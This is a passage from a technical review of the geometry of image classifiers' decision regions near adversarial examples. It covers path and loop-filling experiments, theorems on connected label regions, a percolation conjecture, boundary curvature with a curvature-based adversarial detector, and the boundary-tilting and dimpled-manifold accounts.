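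So at least one surface counted as filled leaves its region in places. A few wrong labels need not mean a hole, because further cutting and repair might route the surface around them. Tests with other thresholds give some support for this. At a quarter of a grey level the procedure filled 214 of 218 loops, and at an eighth it filled 118 of 121. The seven failures occurred because a repair could not find the right label, whereas with the known hole the procedure failed because patches remained after the last round. An earlier version of the paper reported success for all 100 ResNet-50 loops at every threshold, but the current version says the saved records do not support that as a general claim.

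The same tests suggest that much of the surface is accepted because of patch size alone. For 112 loops that succeeded at all the thresholds, the mean number of patches rose from 820 at a threshold of one grey level to 2,636, 8,899 and 29,514 as the threshold halved three times. If small patches soon passed the grid check, this number would level off, but it more than tripled each time, so much of the surface area probably never passed.

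Both surfaces in the label audit came from the network whose loops were easiest to fill. An audit of DenseNet-121 would be more informative, because its average loop needed over five times as many patches.

### Repairs of a twentieth of a grey level

Step 4 uses a targeted change to give a blend the chosen label, so the objection about adversarial repairs in the path searches also applies here. The changes are very small, however. Swaminathan and Akgün reconstructed three finished meshes, two from Swin-T and one from DenseNet-121, which had involved about 22,000 repairs. No new corner moved more than 0.048 of a grey level from the average of its neighbours. Even if such moves added up over ten rounds, they would displace the surface by less than half a grey level.

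In these meshes, every blend that needed repair was within a twentieth of a grey level of the target label's region. An easily fooled network would produce that result. The threshold for accepting a patch unchecked is ten times the largest repair, so a patch near the boundary could easily contain wrong labels between its corners.

However, a loop can remain unfilled even when every repair succeeds. In the artificial classifier, the procedure could move every corner out of the hole but could not close the surface. The same seems to have happened with the 643 unresolved loops in the untrained networks, where the procedure ran out of rounds rather than failing at a repair. But those networks may also have needed larger repairs, so the results do not show how much of the procedure's success in trained networks comes from vulnerability. An adversarially trained network would be the more useful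 comparison, but Swaminathan and Akgün did not test one.

### The 61 loops completed later

The first run on ImageNet filled 5,939 of 6,000 loops. Another 37 stopped because a corner image was invalid, and the remaining 24 had no output file. For each of the 37, Swaminathan and Akgün replaced one corner image, or two in one case, using images with the same predicted label, and then filled the new loop. They reran the other 24 with the original corners.

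On this account, no failed path was replaced. A search for a path that doesn't exist can run forever and might well leave a missing output, but all 24 of those loops succeeded with the same four images. The 37 substitutions are a little less reassuring because the original loops remain untested. Even if all 37 original loops had failed, the success rate would still be 99.4%. An earlier version of the paper reported that some loops failed under the default settings but succeeded after stronger repair. The current version makes no such claim about the invalid corners.

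The substitutions may also have removed some of the most interesting images. A corner qualified only if it kept its label after the researchers saved it to disk and reloaded it. An image that fails this test is presumably very close to a boundary, as an adversarial example made with the smallest possible change would be.

### Newer networks, but only clean corners

Each filled loop has four boundary paths, so the study also repeats the older test for paths between clean images about 24,000 times. Fawzi and colleagues named four networks, all convolutional. The newer study extends the finding to ConvNeXt, a later convolutional design, and to two transformers, ViT and Swin.

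Joining four images in a loop also covers each label somewhat better than joining a single pair. If a region were split evenly into two disconnected pieces, a random pair would land in the same piece half the time, and the test would miss the split. Four random images would all land in the same piece only one time in eight, and otherwise no loop of paths could join them.

Swaminathan and Akgün used only clean images as corners, so they tested no loop through a targeted adversarial example. Some corners were probably mislabeled, because the researchers chose them by the network's label rather than the correct one. ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of ImageNet photographs wrong, so perhaps one corner in four was mislabeled. The altered revolver is also mislabeled, but these photographs were not altered to cause the error.

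The closest thing to evidence about adversarial corners is a smaller test on ResNet-50. For one group of 26 loops, the researchers chose corner images that the network represents very differently in its last hidden layer, and this group happened to include more images near a boundary. The procedure filled all 26, but the median loop needed 12,270 patches, compared with 5,404 for loops whose corners were about as far apart in pixels. An adversarial corner might also make a loop harder to fill without making it impossible.

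The existing method could test this by replacing one golf-ball photograph in the ring with the altered revolver. The median ImageNet loop took between 13 and 35 minutes to fill, depending on the network. If the new loop filled, the different routes from the clean golf balls to the revolver could be deformed into one another, unless a hole too small for the procedure to detect lay between them.

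## Theorems and conjectures on connected regions

Every experiment so far checks finitely many inputs, so it could miss a gap between two of them. A proof would cover every input. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) proved in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* that, in one family of networks, every label region is connected.

The networks are feedforward, which means that they pass numbers through a series of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies an activation function to each result. The theorem has three conditions:

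- The first hidden layer has no more units than the input has numbers, and no later hidden layer has more units than the layer before it.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank. In layers that never grow, this means that no unit's weights are a combination of the other units' weights.
- The activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and onto the real line, so that every real number is a possible output.

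The output layer can have any weights and any number of labels. Leaky ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by a small constant such as 0.01, meets the third condition. The more common ReLU does not meet it because it replaces negative numbers with zero.

In a network that meets all three conditions, a continuous path within the label's region joins any targeted adversarial example to every clean image with the same label. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* includes such a path through an adversarial image. Networks that meet the conditions can still be easy to fool. A linear classifier meets them trivially because it has no hidden layers, yet tiny changes to an image can fool it.

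### From the last layer back to the pixels

The proof starts at the end of the network and works backwards.

1. The scores are linear functions of the last hidden layer's outputs. "Golf ball" beats each rival label in a half-space of those outputs, and the overlap of the half-spaces is convex.
2. Undo the activation function. Since it is continuous, strictly increasing and onto, it has a continuous inverse that works for every real number. The inverse turns any path into another path, so the set may lose its convexity but stays in one piece.
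3. Undo the weights and constants. A full-rank matrix with at least as many inputs as outputs can produce every possible output, so each point on a path comes from some input, and these inputs can vary continuously along the path. If two inputs give the same output, so does every point on the straight line between them, and that line stays in the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier layer, until the set consists of images.

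The path between images in Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network arises in the same way, from a straight line in the last layer.

These steps prove more than the theorem states. Step 2 can bend and stretch the set but cannot tear it, and step 3 only adds dimensions in which the set extends without bound. The region therefore has the same topology as a convex set, so it is simply connected, meaning every loop in it can be filled. Swaminathan and Akgün note that earlier width and depth results do not establish simple connectedness for the classifiers they tested. Those networks do not meet the theorem's conditions.

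### One extra unit can split a region

In a network with a single input x and two hidden ReLU units, one receiving x and the other −x, the units' outputs sum to |x|. If one label's score is this sum and the other label's score is always 1, the network assigns the first label when x is below −1 or above 1. This region is disconnected because any path from −2 to 2 must pass through 0, where the network assigns the other label.

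With leaky ReLU the sum is 0.99|x|, and the region is still in two pieces. This network meets every condition except the limit on width, so the width alone causes the split. The two hidden units receive x and −x, which trace a line in the plane as x varies, and ReLU bends that line into an L. The pairs of outputs that add up to more than 1 form a half-plane, which is convex but contains the far ends of both arms of the L without the corner that joins them.

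The example extends to any number of dimensions d, using a network with one hidden unit for each input and one more for −x₁. If a label's score adds the units for x₁ and −x₁ and ignores the rest, its region is again |x₁| > 1, which is now two half-spaces separated by a slab. Nguyen and colleagues' limit is therefore tight, since a layer of d + 1 units can produce a disconnected region.

A narrow network can also have a disconnected region if its weights lack full rank. With 3,072 inputs, a hidden layer of two units that receive x₁ and −x₁ is well within the width limit, but one unit's weights are the other's with the sign reversed. Random starting weights almost never line up this exactly, but weights that come close have almost the same effect. Suppose the second unit instead receives −x₁ + 0.001x₂ and the activation is leaky ReLU. The weights now have full rank, so the theorem guarantees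 that the region is connected, but its two halves meet only where x₂ is above 1,000, far outside the 0 to 1 range of pixel values.

### Connected in the plane, split inside a square

The theorem is about the whole of d-dimensional space, whereas images lie in the pixel cube. Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, give an example in which the difference matters. Their network has two inputs, both between −1 and 1, and two hidden ReLU units. Inside this square its score simplifies to

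F = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 3/4 − 2·max(0, x₂ − x₁ − 1),

and the label region is where F is negative. F is −0.25 at the lower left corner (−1, −1) and −1.25 at the upper left corner (−1, 1), so both corners are in the region. The line x₂ = x₁ + 1 runs between them. On that line F equals x₁ + 1.25, which is at least 0.25 everywhere in the square, so no path inside the square joins the two corners.

A path that leaves the square does connect the two corners. It passes through (−1.4, −0.4), where the score is −0.15, and the score stays negative along the straight lines from there to both corners. Replacing ReLU with a leaky version of slope 0.01 changes the score at the lower left corner to −0.23 and leaves the other scores used here unchanged. The network then meets all of Nguyen and colleagues' conditions, and its region is connected in the plane but split inside the square. So even when the theorem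 covers a network, the path from an adversarial example to a clean image may have to pass through inputs that are not valid images.

With ordinary ReLU, the region can be disconnected even in the whole plane. In a second example, Beise and colleagues put another ReLU layer in front. Its outputs are never negative, so the later layers receive only points from one quarter of the plane. This removes the detour that joined the two pieces in the first example. Nguyen and colleagues also found a ReLU counterexample, so the onto condition cannot simply be dropped.

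Beise and Dias Da Cruz (2020), in *Topological properties of basins of attraction*, showed that the theorem holds even if the activation function has flat stretches, provided it never decreases and takes every real value. This still excludes ReLU, which is never negative.

*Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) treats two points as connected only if a path within a chosen subset of input space joins them without changing label. Because counting pieces in the full space is impractical, the paper counts them in low-dimensional subsets. It finds that the count correlates with how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data. These counts do not determine how many pieces the whole region has, because a connected region can meet a subset in several separate places. For example, a flat sheet that cuts through both arms of a horseshoe meets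 it in two places.

### Image networks are too wide for the theorem

VGG networks and ResNet-50 fail the width condition at their first layer, and both also use ReLU. Each network takes in 150,528 numbers per photograph. The first layer of a VGG network computes 64 values at each of 224 × 224 positions, or 3,211,264 in all, which is 21 times the size of the input. The first layer of ResNet-50 computes 64 values at each of 112 × 112 positions, or 802,816 in all, which is more than five times the size of the input.

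A small classifier for MNIST digits, whose images have 784 numbers, could meet the theorem's conditions with leaky ReLU layers of 300 and then 100 units, if their weights had full rank. The theorem does not establish whether regions are connected in the large ImageNet networks where Fawzi and colleagues found paths, so those paths need some other explanation.

### Narrow networks have no sealed pockets

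Beise and colleagues proved a weaker result that covers ReLU. If no layer has more units than the input has dimensions, and the activation function is either ReLU or continuous and strictly monotonic, then every connected piece of every label region is unbounded.

In a plane, it takes at least three straight lines to enclose a point, and in d dimensions it takes at least d + 1 flat boundaries. A CIFAR-10 network with ten labels separates each label from the others by nine flat boundaries in the last layer, far too few to enclose a region in 3,072 dimensions. Earlier layers cannot enclose it either if they are narrow.

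This result rules out the most literal version of Szegedy and colleagues' pockets. If such a network labels an altered revolver "golf ball", the connected piece of the "golf ball" region around that image extends beyond any box drawn around it, including the box of 8 grey levels that attackers are usually allowed. It does not show that the piece contains a clean golf ball, because a region can have several unbounded pieces that do not touch, such as the two half-spaces where |x₁| > 1.

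A related result by Beise and Dias Da Cruz concerns narrow networks with a single output and a continuous activation that never decreases. Within any bounded set of inputs, the output is highest somewhere on the edge of the set. The lead of "golf ball" over "revolver", meaning the golf-ball score minus the revolver score, is an output of this kind. Among all the images within 8 grey levels of a clean revolver, the lead is therefore greatest at an image in which at least one pixel value has changed by the full 8. Inside this set, the lead has no isolated peak where every small change to the image would reduce it.

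Beise and colleagues tested whether the width limit shows up in training by having networks classify points on two spheres, one inside the other and half its radius. They used 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions, with 1, 2 or 10 layers, and trained each of 24 settings 100 times. Networks no wider than the input never classified every test point correctly. Networks with one more unit per layer sometimes did, but never in some of the settings with 8 and 20 dimensions.

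The limit made no visible difference on real images. Networks much narrower than the input learned every training image in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a set of handwritten letters. Evidently no class in these collections surrounds another the way the outer sphere surrounds the inner one. Beise and colleagues ask whether the limit would matter if one compared width with the smaller number of dimensions in which the images actually vary.

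Later theorems describe other arrangements that narrow networks cannot separate. *Dimensionality reduction and width of deep neural networks based on topological degree theory* (2025) shows that, for a class of activation functions, a network no wider than its input cannot separate certain pairs of linked sets. Two interlocking rings of a chain are a familiar example of a link.

*Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) considers residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Suppose one class lies inside a ring of another. The ideal boundary would be a closed curve around the inner class, but a narrow residual network's boundary has to run out to the edge of the allowed inputs. This opens a "tunnel" through the ring, and the network mislabels any point of the ring inside it. Fan and Yezzi suspected that large image networks also make mistakes along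 connections they are forced to create, but the tunnel result supports this only for narrow networks.

### Percolation in untrained networks

Vrabel and colleagues take a different approach and look for a reason in the number of dimensions. They conjecture that in a network with random, untrained weights, two random inputs with nearly the same output are almost certainly joined by a path along which the output hardly changes. The chance of an exception should shrink exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Their argument goes as follows:

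1. Cut the input space into cubes so small that the output barely changes within any one of them. Such cubes exist because there is a limit to how fast the output of a given network can change.
2. Choose a narrow range of outputs, and call a cube open if its outputs fall in that range.
3. Assume that each cube is open with probability p, independently of all the others.
4. Join open cubes that are neighbours. If a chain of open cubes links two inputs, so does a path of nearly constant output.

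Step 4 turns the problem into percolation, the study of when open cells in a grid form large connected clusters. In a flat grid, each square has four neighbours, and a cluster spreads across the whole grid only if p is above about 0.59. In d dimensions, each cube shares a face with 2d others, so a much smaller p is enough. With 3,072 dimensions and p = 0.01, a cube has 6,144 neighbours, about 61 of them open on average. The chance that none is open is 0.99 to the power 6,144, or less than 2 in 10²⁷. Almost every open cube therefore belongs to one enormous cluster. Vrabel and colleagues count d neighbours instead of 2d, which halves the average to about 31, but the conclusion is the same.

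Vrabel and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption in step 3 is false, which is why they call the claim a conjecture. The assumption also conflicts with step 1, because cubes small enough for the output to barely change across them must have nearly the same output as their neighbours. The output cannot be 0.3 in one cube and 0.8 in the next, but independence would allow that.

They reply that outputs at nearby inputs tend to be positively correlated, which should make paths more common than the independent model predicts. That is plausible, but positive correlation does not always help. If a network's output depended only on the first pixel value, all the cubes in a slab with the same first value would be perfectly correlated, either all open or all closed. The problem would then have one dimension instead of 3,072, and a single closed slab would block every path across it.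 With p = 0.01, two open slabs that are not next to each other would almost never connect. This case is extreme, because a random network normally depends on all its inputs, but a proof would have to rule out anything like it.

The conjecture is about two inputs chosen at random, so even a proof would not fully cover adversarial examples. If the pixel cube were cut into only ten slices per dimension, there would be 10³⁰⁷² small cubes. Under the independent model, an open cube would have no open neighbour with probability 2 in 10²⁷ or slightly less, which still leaves more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ isolated open cubes. A random input would almost never land in one, but an attacker searches near a particular image, and the model gives no estimate of how often such a search ends in an isolated cube.

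Vrabel and colleagues tested the conjecture on an untrained ResNet-18 that takes CIFAR-10-sized inputs. An untrained network has no natural examples of a label, so they adjusted random noise until the loss for a label fell below 0.0005. They made two inputs this way, discouraging fine-grained patterns in one so that the two would differ. The straight line between them had a loss barrier. Two rounds of their bypass procedure produced a path of four straight segments along which the loss stayed below 0.001.

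They show only this one pair. They also tried GoogLeNet, which has 150,528 inputs, but the adjustment never reached a low enough loss, probably because of the high dimension. This failure does not count against the conjecture, because there were not yet any endpoints to connect. But the conjecture is about what happens as the number of dimensions grows without limit, and the test went only as far as 3,072.

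They also tracked the barrier on the straight line between inputs while the same kind of network trained, using five pairs of inputs grown from noise for each label. The barriers fell early in training, then levelled off and began to vary more. Training therefore seems to make connections straighter at first, at least between these synthetic inputs. The loop study also supports this, since its procedure filled every loop in the trained CIFAR-100 networks but left many unresolved in the untrained ones.

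### Counting the directions that leave a score unchanged

Balasubramanian and colleagues give a counting argument for their straight high-confidence lines. If a line crosses n linear pieces of a ReLU network with d inputs, there is typically a (d − n)-dimensional space of directions that leave a given score unchanged on all n pieces. In three dimensions, for example, two neighbouring pieces each have a plane of directions that leave the score unchanged on that piece, and the two planes typically share a line. With 3,072 inputs and 100 pieces, 2,972 dimensions remain.

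The count considers only one score, but the label depends on how that score compares with the others. Keeping all 999 differences between the golf-ball score and the other scores constant uses up to 999 dimensions per piece, so a line through an ImageNet network could exhaust all 150,528 dimensions after 151 pieces. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the label can stay the same through many changes in the scores.

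A line between two photographs can also cross many pieces. Each unit in the first layer of a VGG network switches on or off at most once along a straight line, and each switch begins a new piece. If one in twenty of the layer's 3.2 million units switched, all at different points, the line would cross about 160,000 pieces, more than the number of dimensions. Counting pieces would then not guarantee a shared direction, even for a single score. Many shared directions could still exist, because the gradients on neighbouring pieces may be nearly the same, but that would depend on the particular network.

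Even where many shared directions exist, the score stays constant along the straight line between an altered image of a revolver and a clean image of a golf ball only if that line happens to follow one of those directions. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that the confidence collapses along most such lines.

### A wide network with an isolated adversarial example

No general theorem can guarantee connected label regions for networks wider than their input. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) shows that a ReLU network of width d + 1 can separate any collection of disjoint sets in d dimensions, however tangled, provided each set is closed and bounded. The proof uses an older result by Hanin and Sellke that networks of this width can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set to any desired accuracy.

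The theorem makes it possible to construct an isolated adversarial example. One set contains all the clean golf ball images from a dataset and a slightly altered revolver image. A second set contains the clean revolver images and a thin shell that surrounds the altered image at half its distance from the nearest clean image. The two sets are disjoint, closed and bounded, so some network of width d + 1 labels everything in the first "golf ball" and everything in the second "revolver". Every path from the altered image to a clean golf ball image crosses the shell, where the label is "revolver". The altered image is therefore a targeted adversarial example that no path within the "golf ball" region connects to a clean golf ball image, even though the network classifies every clean image in the dataset correctly.

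Nothing suggests that ordinary training would produce this network, which might need very many layers. But because it exists, a theorem about wide networks cannot assume only width and correct labels. It would also have to use some property of the weights that training finds. The width theorems hold for every choice of weights that meets their conditions, and the percolation conjecture is about random weights, so neither guarantees that a trained wide network connects its adversarial examples to clean images.

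Vrabel and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that training may favour functions that change little between similar inputs. This would help paths stay inside a label region, though they stress that the idea is speculation. Adversarial examples fit poorly with it, because each one shows a trained network's output changing a great deal between two nearly identical images.

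## The shape of the boundary near clean images

The path and surface searches examine the inside of a label region. How the boundary curves near a clean image also gives a clue to the region on the other side. A small, round pocket of the wrong label would have a sharply curved surface, while a region that stretches all the way to clean images of that label could have an almost flat one.

### Curvature and its sign

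Take a clean image x, and let z be the nearest point on the boundary between the image's own label and a rival label. Let F be the rival's score minus the score for the image's own label. F is negative at x and zero on the boundary, and its gradient ∇F(z) points directly away from x. Choose a direction v that runs along the boundary at z, and cut through the space with the plane that contains v and ∇F(z). The boundary appears in this cut as a curve. Fawzi and colleagues measure the curvature of that curve, which they call the normal curvature:

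κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖).

Here H is the Hessian of F, the matrix of its second derivatives, and vᵀHv measures how fast the slope of F changes along v. If κ is zero, the boundary is flat along v. Otherwise it bends like a circle of radius 1/|κ|.

The principal directions summarise how the boundary bends at z. The first is the direction of greatest curvature, and each later one is the direction of greatest curvature among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10 images, there are 3,071.

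If a label region is a ball of radius 5 with a clean image at its centre, the boundary bends round the image and the curvature κ is +0.2 in every direction. If the rival label fills the ball instead and the clean image lies outside, the boundary bends away from the image and κ is −0.2. Negative curvature therefore means the rival region bulges towards the clean image. The image's own region is not convex there, because a straight segment between two of its points on either side of the bulge can pass through the rival region.

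Swapping the two labels in F reverses every sign. This probably explains an inconsistency in the preprint, where Fawzi and colleagues describe the average curvature near clean images as negative but report it as positive in a table. Their detector puts the rival label first, as F does here, and uses negative curvature to identify clean images.

### Nearly flat in most directions

Fawzi and colleagues studied two convolutional networks, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN). For each network, they found the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 random CIFAR-10 validation images and calculated the principal curvatures there. On average, the large majority of the curvatures were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, with a bias towards negative values, and the same bias appeared in ImageNet networks.

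The flatness counts against small round pockets, since a ball-shaped pocket of radius R would have a curvature of −1/R in all 3,071 directions. The negative bias is harder to interpret, because a pocket would produce it but so would the blunt tip of a large region, and curvature at a single point cannot show how far back the region extends. Balasubramanian and colleagues found limbs that reach from a clean image towards a picture of another class and end just short of it. Seen from that picture, the end of such a limb would look like a blunt tip.

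Part of the bias may also come from measuring at the nearest boundary point. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, note that the curvature there can be positive only if the radius of curvature exceeds the distance to the boundary. If the boundary curved around the image more tightly, another boundary point would be nearer. Negative curvature has no such limit, so strong curvature at these points is more likely to be negative.

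### Curved directions and vulnerable directions

Fawzi and colleagues next asked whether the boundary curves in the same directions near different images. They collected the most curved directions near 100 training images and extracted the 200 directions that best captured them. Near 1,000 other images, the boundary was much more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones. Displayed as images, these leading directions look like small patches of stripes.

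They then measured how much of various vectors lies within the space spanned by the 200 directions. A value of 1 would mean the vector lies entirely in that space.

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Slight shift of the whole picture | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The 200 directions make up 6.5% of the 3,072 dimensions, so a random vector should have 6.5% of its squared length there, which gives the 0.25 in the table. Adversarial perturbations have about 40% of their squared length in these directions, while differences between images have only about 1%. In a separate test, LeNet mislabelled far more images when noise was confined to the 200 directions than when the noise excluded them.

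A principal direction at a given image runs along the boundary, at right angles to that image's own shortest perturbation, so the overlap is not automatic. The overlap means that the boundary bends near some images in the same directions in which other images are easiest to push across it.

Fawzi and colleagues use the low curvature in the directions of differences between images to explain why straight lines between clean images usually stay in their label region. But Vrabel and colleagues found high loss barriers in GoogLeNet on lines such as the one from an altered revolver to a clean golf ball, where the same reasoning should apply. The adversarial change is tiny compared with the difference between the two photographs, so it barely affects the direction of the line. The curvature at one point beside a clean image is evidently a poor guide to what happens along such a long line.

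### Close in fifty directions at once

Paiton and colleagues measured how many separate directions lead to a boundary within a short distance. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images, ten per label, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 perturbations. They tested ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each with ordinary and with adversarial training.

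The reported accuracy figures imply that, in one ordinary network, a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.25, or little more than one grey level per pixel value, changed the label of 98 of the 100 images along the first direction and 89 along the tenth. At length 0.5, it changed all 100 labels along each of the first ten directions. In the adversarially trained counterpart, a perturbation of length 0.5 changed 28 labels along the first direction and four along the tenth.

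A single flat boundary could not produce this result. The shortest perturbation meets it at a right angle, so every direction perpendicular to that perturbation runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With ten labels, a linear classifier has nine flat boundaries around each region, which could supply at most nine perpendicular directions that lead to a boundary. For the boundary to be close in 50 directions, it must bend around the image in some directions, or several pieces of it must lie nearby. The boundary can still be flat in most directions, since 50 is a small fraction of the 3,072 dimensions.

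The researchers also sampled random directions within the space spanned by the perturbations. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions. They counted only boundary points inside the pixel cube, and in the ordinary network they found such points for at least 40% of the sampled directions. So the boundary is close in a broad range of directions, but in many others it may lie outside the range of valid images.

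Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the idea that adversarial examples are isolated. The results are good evidence against thin spikes of a wrong label, because the boundary stays close over a wide range of directions. They do not show whether the region behind the boundary connects to clean images. The search stops where the label changes, so it does not measure how far the new label continues, and different directions often lead to different wrong labels.

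To measure curvature, they used 50 correctly classified test images and replaced the networks' usual ReLU units with ELU, a smoother kind. The replacement matters because a ReLU network's scores are linear within each piece, so their second derivatives are zero there. Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. In the ordinary network, the average curvature tended to be negative, as Fawzi and colleagues had found. Curvature was stronger in the adversarial directions than in random ones, which supports the link between curvature and vulnerability. The boundary was also more curved on average at points between a test image and an adversarial example than at points between two test images.

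Adversarial training made the boundary flatter in both places. Training method affected distance and curvature much more than the network's design or accuracy did. Paiton and colleagues say their method corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates, and they list two papers led by Moosavi-Dezfooli among the work they improve on. Their measurements still show the main qualitative findings of 2018.

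### A detector based on the sign

An adversarial example made with the smallest possible change lies just past the boundary, so the boundary's curvature has the opposite sign when measured from there. Where the boundary bulges towards the clean image, its curvature is negative from the clean side and positive from the altered side. Fawzi and colleagues used this difference to detect altered images. The sign of the average curvature correctly identified 97% of clean and 96% of altered images for LeNet, and 94% and 93% for NiN.

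Computing every principal curvature is too expensive for ImageNet photographs, so the practical version estimates the average:

1. Compare the label the network gives the image with each of the other labels in turn.
2. Estimate the curvature along several random directions, at the image itself instead of at the boundary point, and average the results over all the other labels.
3. If the average is above a chosen threshold, flag the image as altered.
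4. Return the label with the highest positive curvature as the probable original label.

With the best threshold, the detector was over 95% accurate on GoogLeNet. With the threshold at zero, it recovered the original label of altered images 92% of the time for GoogLeNet, 88% for CaffeNet and 74% for VGG-19. It needed no training on altered images. Fawzi and colleagues report that it outperformed SafetyNet, a detector published the same year.

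These results are for DeepFool, which makes very small, untargeted changes. When the researchers doubled the perturbations or multiplied them by five, detection became less accurate, because an image further past the boundary may no longer have the same curved surface beside it. They therefore proposed combining the method with detectors that do better on larger changes. An attacker could presumably evade detection by pushing an image slightly further past the boundary than necessary. Vrabel and colleagues' altered image of a revolver, which GoogLeNet labelled "golf ball" with very high confidence, is an example of an image pushed further than necessary.

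The 2026 measurements by Paiton and colleagues support the detector's premise for ordinary networks, where average curvature near clean images again tended to be negative. They also suggest a limitation, because adversarial training flattens the boundary, which weakens the difference the detector relies on. Neither finding is a direct test of the detector.

### Boundary tilting

Researchers have offered several geometric explanations for why the boundary passes so close to clean images, including tilting, dimples and bridges. All three are compatible with a path from a targeted adversarial example to clean images of the target label, so finding such a path does not distinguish between them, but they predict different shapes for the path.

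Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, observe that real images fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible images. A boundary can separate the classes well along this surface and still tilt so far toward it that it stays close to the images on either side. A small step off the surface then takes an image across the boundary.

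They work this out for linear classifiers. Suppose the two classes differ along one informative direction, and the images have only a millionth as much variance along another. Let θ be the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the informative direction. For normally distributed data, tilting the boundary from θ = 9° to θ = 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the images. But the distance from a typical image to the boundary shrinks in proportion to cos θ, to about a sixth of its original value. Further tilting can make adversarial perturbations arbitrarily small with almost no effect on accuracy.

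This differs from the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, which relies on the number of dimensions. Tanay and Griffin object that in a larger image the classifier's score grows along with the effect of the perturbation. They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each version. Fooling either classifier on 99% of test digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

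Tanay and Griffin argue that training tilts the boundary when the classifier fits accidental details of the training images. They trained a linear classifier on 3s and 7s with different penalties on large weights. As the penalty weakened, the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7 grew from 4° to 83°. The error on test digits was lowest at an intermediate setting. Further tilting only fitted the training digits more closely, and the adversarial changes became faint and noise-like, like those that fool GoogLeNet. Because of this resemblance, they suspected that deep networks suffer from a non-linear form of tilting. They experimented only on linear classifiers, so this remains a hypothesis.

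In the linear case, the account predicts that the path can always be a straight line, because both regions remain half-spaces however far the flat boundary tilts. The high barriers in GoogLeNet contradict this prediction, but a curved path could still exist if the tilted boundary also bends. A tilt alone also cannot explain the closeness in 50 directions.

The measurements by Fawzi and colleagues fit the central idea of tilting better, since tilting predicts that adversarial perturbations point in directions along which images hardly vary. The 200 shared directions contain 36% to 41% of the squared length of adversarial perturbations but only about 1% of the squared difference between two images. A random set of 200 directions would contain more than six times as much of the squared difference between images.

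### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, also place real images on a thin surface, or manifold, but argue that the boundary runs alongside this surface instead of cutting across it. If the surface were a flat sheet with clean images of revolvers and golf balls scattered over it, the boundary would be a second sheet that passes just below each revolver and just above each golf ball. The classifier would label everything above the boundary "revolver" and everything below it "golf ball".

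"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" proposes that training shapes the decision boundary in two phases. In a fast "clinging" phase, the boundary moves close to the surface in input space where real images lie. In a slower "dimpling" phase, it develops shallow bulges that put each training image on the correct side. Shallow bulges are enough because the network makes its scores change steeply in directions perpendicular to the surface. This steepness also makes the network easy to fool. An attacker can move an image of a revolver a tiny distance perpendicular to the surface, across the boundary and into a vast region of inputs that the network labels "golf ball" although they look nothing like one. The change resembles noise because it points away from all real images, including those of golf balls.

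On this account, a path from the altered revolver to a clean golf ball can go further down until it is clear of the dimples, sideways until it is underneath the golf ball, and then up to it. The label stays "golf ball" throughout because the boundary passes above the golf ball. A straight line between the two images rises gradually and may run into the dimples beneath other revolver-like images. The detour only needs to be about as deep as the dimples, which is roughly the size of an adversarial perturbation. Of the accounts considered here, this one most naturally explains how a straight line can meet a high barrier while a nearly straight path beside it stays inside the region.

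A simple test would be to add the altered revolver's perturbation, at full strength or somewhat more, to every blend of the revolver and the golf ball. If the whole series then lies below the boundary, the network should label every picture "golf ball". A failure would be less informative, because blends of photographs are not natural images and the direction that leads straight off the surface may change along the series.

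Some of Shamir and colleagues' evidence is visual. They trained small networks on points along a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three dimensions, where one can watch the boundary approach the data and then bend. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary. This distance fell rapidly during the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further, which matches the two phases. But the distance was already small before training began, and a short distance does not show that the boundary runs parallel to the image surface.

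They also split adversarial perturbations into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. They approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. In their examples, the perpendicular part was almost enough to change the label by itself, while the part along the surface barely affected the scores. The part along the surface still looked meaningful. For instance, when an attack changed the label of an 8 to 2, this part began to open the loops of the 8. Attacks restricted to the surface needed much larger changes than unrestricted attacks, while attacks restricted to perpendicular directions needed only slightly larger ones. Some of this is to be expected whatever the shape of the boundary, because if the surface has a hundredth as many dimensions as the whole space, a random vector has only about a tenth of its length along it.

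The account also offers an explanation for a puzzling result from Ilyas and colleagues in 2019. They trained a new network only on adversarial images, each labeled with the wrong class it had been built to receive, and the network still classified many clean images correctly. On the dimpled account, the altered revolvers all lie slightly below the surface and the altered golf balls slightly above it. A boundary that bends only as far as it must to separate them by their wrong labels ends up close to the original boundary, below the clean revolvers and above the clean golf balls.

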